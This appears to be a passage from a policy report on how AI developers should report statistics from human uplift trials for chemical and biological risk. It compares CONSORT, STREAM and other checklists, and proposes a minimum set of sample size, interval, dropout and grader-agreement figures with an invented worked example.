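The case for large trials is strongest when a developer must rule out a dangerous effect. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends choosing a sample size large enough to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), based on a pilot study, argues that seeking statistical power "does not make sense for uplift studies", which should instead describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour. One reason it gives is that regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. But developers do need one when they compare a trial's result with a rule-out threshold, and a description of behaviour can't show that uplift is below that threshold.

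Detailed records can make a large trial useful for longer. SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", benchmark results that track how much a model helps people in practice. If participants failed because a model gave them a particular kind of bad advice, researchers can write benchmark questions to check whether later models still give it. SecureBio and RAND began this work for cloning in their reanalysis of the laboratory trial.

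It makes sense for a developer releasing models every few weeks to run benchmarks on each model and put the money for several small laboratory trials into one large shared trial. But SecureBio counts only one laboratory trial so far as large enough, and researchers can't tell from that trial how quickly uplift rises as benchmark scores improve. If the next large trial had separate arms for an older and a newer model, researchers could begin to estimate that relationship from a single trial.

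## What reporting proposals ask for

Many of the calculations so far have relied on guesses about details the developer already had, such as a standard deviation, the control arm's average or the meaning of "±". Several groups have proposed lists of what an evaluation report should contain, and most of the statistical items would add only a few sentences to a system card.

### Who wrote the proposals and whom they bind

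The most established reporting checklist is medicine's CONSORT, which covers randomised trials. An international group of trial researchers and journal editors issued the current version, CONSORT 2025, and many medical journals require authors to follow it. AI developers do not have to follow it, but its statistical items fit uplift trials with little change. Hong and colleagues used it to report their 153-person laboratory trial.

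Researchers at SecureBio, Stanford University, the evaluation group METR and the research institute GovAI wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 outside experts, some of them at AI companies. It has 28 reporting criteria, and its first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. An appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift trials and refers researchers to CONSORT and other medical guidelines, and to registries used in economics and psychology. STREAM is voluntary for developers.

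*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives 33 guidelines that apply directly to uplift trials. Its authors, researchers at several universities and institutes, describe the guidelines as a starting point and note that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves a study.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes uplift studies from its best-practice guide, which is about automated tests, and refers readers to earlier suggestions from RAND. A related post on a Canadian government site, the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, gives general advice for evaluators of every kind. (AAIMES is the same network under its initials.)

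*Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) contains a checklist for a related problem, the human scores that developers compare with a model's score. Uplift trials differ because they compare people with people rather than with a model.

The requirements with more force are less specific. According to the International Network, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the test supports the conclusion drawn from it), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. Developers choose whether to sign the code. None of these requirements is a numerical threshold, so a developer still has to decide how many participants are enough. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of their interview study, adds that laws in New York and California require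 public reporting of safety evaluations. A developer could meet a general duty to report without including an uncertainty interval.

### The number of people and the reason for it

Under CONSORT, researchers report how many people they assigned to each arm, how many they analysed, and how they decided on the sample size, including all the assumptions behind the calculation. Readers can then check those assumptions afterwards. Hong and colleagues published theirs, so readers can see how the laboratory trial lost much of its power.

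STREAM requires reporting the size of the human comparison group, but not explaining why that size was chosen. It cites Wei and colleagues' advice that researchers should ideally use a power calculation to choose the size.

The *Principles* paper goes further and suggests what to put into the calculation. Researchers without good evidence about the likely effect should plan for one of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and use a significance threshold of 0.005. With 80% power, the number of people per arm is then:

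n = 2 × (2.81 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. Detecting a d of 0.4 takes about 170 people per arm, and detecting a d of 0.3 takes about 300. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from under 20 participants to almost 5,000, and the median study had 110 across all its arms. No arm in the controlled trials from Anthropic's system cards had more than 12 participants.

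For many uplift trials on written plans, these sample sizes are larger than necessary because the effect can be several times the paper's default. A developer with evidence for a large effect could use the same calculation to justify a smaller trial. This is a good reason to require developers to explain their sample size without prescribing one. A developer that could recruit only twenty specialists before release can give that as its explanation, provided it also states what size of effect a trial of twenty could detect.

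The *Principles* paper also asks researchers to record the minimum detectable effect, together with the main outcome and the smallest effect that would matter in practice. STREAM's appendix on uplift trials recommends being clear about what an experiment does and doesn't have the power to show, especially when the sample is small. CONSORT has no separate item for this, but the assumptions behind a sample size normally include the effect the researchers hoped to detect.

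### Which interval to report

A post by the AAIMES Network recommends confidence intervals for "almost all evaluations". In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. The post doesn't say how it calculated the interval, but Wilson's method, a standard method for percentages, gives the same figures. If eight of ten people succeed at a task, Wilson's method gives a 95% interval from 49% to 94%.

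Under STREAM, a report needs a measure of uncertainty for the model's score and, for full credit, another for the human group. A confidence interval must come with its confidence level, a requirement that would have prevented the confusion over the undefined "±" in Anthropic's 2025 trial. For full credit, the numbers must also appear in the text, a table or a clearly labelled graph, so error bars without numbers are not enough. The *Principles* paper lists standard deviations and 95% intervals as separate items, which also lets readers tell them apart.

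CONSORT asks researchers to report the estimated effect and its precision, such as a 95% confidence interval. For success-or-failure outcomes, it asks for both the absolute and the relative effect. These estimates are useful in an uplift trial because the developer's decision depends on the difference or ratio between the arms.

Separate intervals for each arm are a poor substitute for an interval on the difference between arms, because readers tend to check whether they overlap. The AAIMES Network makes this comparison when it correctly warns that a model scoring 87 may not really be better than one scoring 83. But if both arms have the same standard error, their 95% intervals overlap until the averages are 3.9 standard errors apart, even though the difference is already statistically significant at about 2.8. A reader who looks for overlap could therefore dismiss a significant uplift, which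 is the more dangerous mistake in a safety test.

### Plans, dropouts and graders

A developer that chooses its main outcome after seeing the data can choose the most convenient one. The *Principles* paper therefore recommends publicly registering the protocol and analysis plan before the trial, with a single main outcome. If researchers change how they measure that outcome, they should report the results using both measures. CONSORT requires researchers to say where readers can find the registration, protocol and analysis plan.

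STREAM concentrates on thresholds. It asks developers to state which scores would indicate a dangerous ability, whether they set those scores before or after the test, and which results would have led them to a higher risk rating. For full credit, developers should also say whether they registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. Registering with a third party suits a company that doesn't want to reveal an unreleased model.

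STREAM's sample text lists five conditions that would count towards a higher risk rating, including a "novice uplift effect of at least 30 percentage points", but doesn't specify whether the 30 points refers to the estimate or to the upper end of the interval. A plan should specify which before anyone sees the data.

Registration would also reveal when a result is missing. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, the researchers expected three to remain unpublished for commercial or security reasons. If every trial were registered, even in a confidential register held by a government institute, a developer couldn't publish only the reassuring results unnoticed.

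Dropouts matter most in small trials. CONSORT requires the number of people lost or excluded from each arm, with reasons, and the *Principles* paper adds that researchers should run the analysis both with and without the people they excluded. In the invented trial with ten people per arm, the model arm averaged 45, the control arm averaged 30, and the p-value was 0.08. If the two weakest people in the model arm had left early, the remaining eight would have averaged 51 and the p-value would have fallen to about 0.01. If the report gave only the final counts, eight with the model and ten controls, readers could not tell that dropouts had lowered the p-value.

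When people grade answers by hand, STREAM asks how many graders marked each answer, whether they knew its source, how they settled disagreements and how closely they agreed. The *Principles* paper has a similar guideline. CONSORT asks who did not know which group each participant was in, but it has no separate item for agreement between graders, perhaps because many medical outcomes, such as deaths, need little interpretation.

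### What three model reports disclosed

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison excluded uplift trials, but it shows how developers reported uncertainty for tests that are much easier to repeat.

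All three companies used a version of the same virology test. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its result, but it left out the human expert scores that the other two reports included. No single report therefore gave readers everything they needed to judge whether the model was better than an expert.

When Reed and colleagues compared Gemini's results with expert scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. A firmer conclusion would need uncertainty intervals for both the model and the experts.

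Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any report. The unmet criteria included the one on evidence that would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests, but Reed and colleagues wanted to know how the results would combine to produce a higher risk rating.

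The total number of criteria met can be misleading, because a developer could raise its total considerably without adding any intervals. Google DeepMind met at most five of the 19 criteria that applied to any one test, compared with up to 11 for the other two companies, but only Google DeepMind gave labelled intervals for the virology test.

The comparison has some limits. The three reports are more than a year old and predate STREAM, so the companies could not have followed it. All three assessors helped write the standard, although they sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections. They also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Anthropic's later cards give labelled intervals for some automated tests, but still give none in the text about human trials.

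### A minimum set

The table compares four of the proposals by the statistics they request.

| | CONSORT 2025 | *Principles* | STREAM | AAIMES Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to uplift trials | Yes, if randomised | Yes | Only in an appendix | In general terms |
| People per arm | Yes | Yes | Size of human comparison group | No |
| Reason for that number | Yes, with assumptions | Yes, with a power calculation | Advised, not required | No |
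| Interval | For the effect | For the effect, at 95% | For each score | For almost all results |
| Meaning of "±" | No separate item | Standard deviations and intervals listed separately | Confidence level required | No |
| Planned analysis | Yes | Yes, registered publicly | Risk thresholds and when they were set | No |
| Minimum detectable effect | Through the assumptions | Yes | Appendix only | No |
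| Dropouts | By arm, with reasons | Exclusions, with counts and reasons | No | No |
| Grader agreement | No separate item | Yes | Yes | Only checks on automated grading |

The interval is the only statistic that all four request. Every other one appears in at least two of the proposals, and none of them conflict, so a reasonable minimum for an uplift trial would be:

- the number of people assigned to each arm and the number analysed, with the reasons for any difference
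- the reason for the sample size, and the smallest effect the trial could detect with 80% power
- the average and standard deviation in each arm, labelled as such
- the effect, its 95% interval and the method used to calculate it
- the main outcome, the planned analysis and the risk threshold, with the date when the developer fixed them
- the number of graders, whether they knew which arm each piece of work came from, and how closely they agreed

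All of this fits in one paragraph. The following example uses the scores from the invented trial and adds some details:

> We randomly assigned 22 biologists to write a plan with the internet alone or with the internet and the model, 11 to each arm. One person in each arm fell ill on the first day, so we analysed ten per arm. We could not recruit more people before release. A trial of this size has 80% power to detect a difference of 24 points. Two graders, who did not know the arms, marked each plan out of 100 (intraclass correlation 0.75). The average score was 30 without the model and 45 with it (standard deviation 18 in both arms), a difference of 15 points (95% confidence interval −2 to 32, t-distribution). Two people without the model and four with it wrote plans free of critical failures, a difference of 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval −19 to 52, Newcombe's method). A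 month before the trial, we gave a government institute our analysis plan. The analysis plan named the average score as the main outcome and allowed ordinary safeguards only if the upper end of the interval for the difference in average scores was below 20 points. The upper end was 32, so we applied stronger safeguards.

The same developer could have written "we found no statistically significant uplift", which would be true but would leave readers with the opposite impression.

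STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a developer can meet every criterion with a flawed test. Statistics may not be the part that researchers find hardest. Paskov and colleagues sorted the problems their interviewees raised into three kinds of validity. They left out a fourth, which concerns statistical estimation, because the problems were in defining the outcome, choosing a fair control and keeping the model unchanged during the study. Uncertainty intervals don't account for those problems. But weaknesses in sample size and spread are the easiest to disclose, and readers can't weigh the others properly without knowing how much of the result might be chance.

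### Sensitive results

The main objection to fuller reporting is that details of a weapons-related trial could help an attacker. Paskov and colleagues report that published uplift studies often omit important methods for safety reasons, and give Anthropic as an example.

The concern is justified for the task itself, the participants' plans, the model's answers and some results. A table showing which steps of a project the model helped with most would show an attacker where to use it, and a description of why graders disagreed might reveal which approaches work. STREAM's solution is for the developer to give these details to an independent party, such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in the report.

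Evaluators can report the minimum set without revealing how to make a weapon. It includes the number of participants, the standard deviations, the uncertainty interval and how it was calculated, the dropouts and the grader agreement. The main outcome can be described as vaguely as "score on a planning task". The AAIMES Network's list of what evaluators should keep from the public covers dangerous test material, methods of getting around safeguards, and test questions that could end up in training data, but no summary statistics.

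Developers such as Anthropic have already published average scores, which are arguably the most sensitive numbers in the set because a large uplift shows attackers that the model is useful to them. Adding the interval to a published average gives an attacker almost nothing and helps everyone else judge how far to trust the result.

Publishing individual scores may also compromise participants' privacy. A reader who knows that the control arm consisted of three chemists from one firm might work out who did badly. Developers can avoid this by publishing the scores without biographical details.

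### Release schedules

STREAM acknowledges that developers work to aggressive commercial schedules, and that in past releases the staff responsible have had only days or hours to consider the results. A long reporting checklist could take up time better spent on the evaluation.

Some items in the minimum set take more work than others. Anyone with the participants' scores can calculate the averages, standard deviations and interval in a few minutes. The counts of people and dropouts come from the trial's records. A power calculation and an analysis plan take longer the first time, but a developer that repeats the same trial with each new model can reuse most of both. Only grader agreement takes a lot of time every time, because at least two people must mark the same work. With 20 plans at two hours each, a second grader adds 40 hours. If specialists are scarce, the second grader could mark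 a random sample of the plans, and the developer could report how many.

Preparing the plan early also saves time, since nobody has to debate the threshold during the week of release. While drafting STREAM, the team wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria.

A release deadline is a better reason for running a small trial than for reporting one incompletely, because the developer can publish any numbers that aren't ready at release in a later revision of the system card.

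### Intervals from very small groups

Another objection, which is partly right, is that an interval calculated from three or six people looks more scientific than it is. The calculation depends on the standard deviation, which is hard to estimate from a small group. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% range for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate with ten people, and from about 0.5 to 6.3 times with three.

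The t-distribution allows for this by extending the interval 4.3 standard errors on either side of the average when there are three people. But it can't correct for scores that are far from a bell curve. Suppose four in five people without the model score 0 and the fifth does well. Three control participants would then all score 0 about half the time. Their standard deviation would be 0, and the formula would give an interval from 0 to 0, as though there were no uncertainty. The exact method for counts of successes avoids this problem because its upper bound stays high when nobody in a small group succeeds.

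An average looks even more precise without its interval, so leaving the interval out doesn't help. For trial arms with fewer than about ten people, it is better to give the interval, name the method used to calculate it, and round to whole points. Printing every score beside the interval also lets readers see whether the result depends on one unusual person.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends favoring detailed description over statistical power. Researchers who do this can still report how many people took part, how many dropped out and what each participant achieved.
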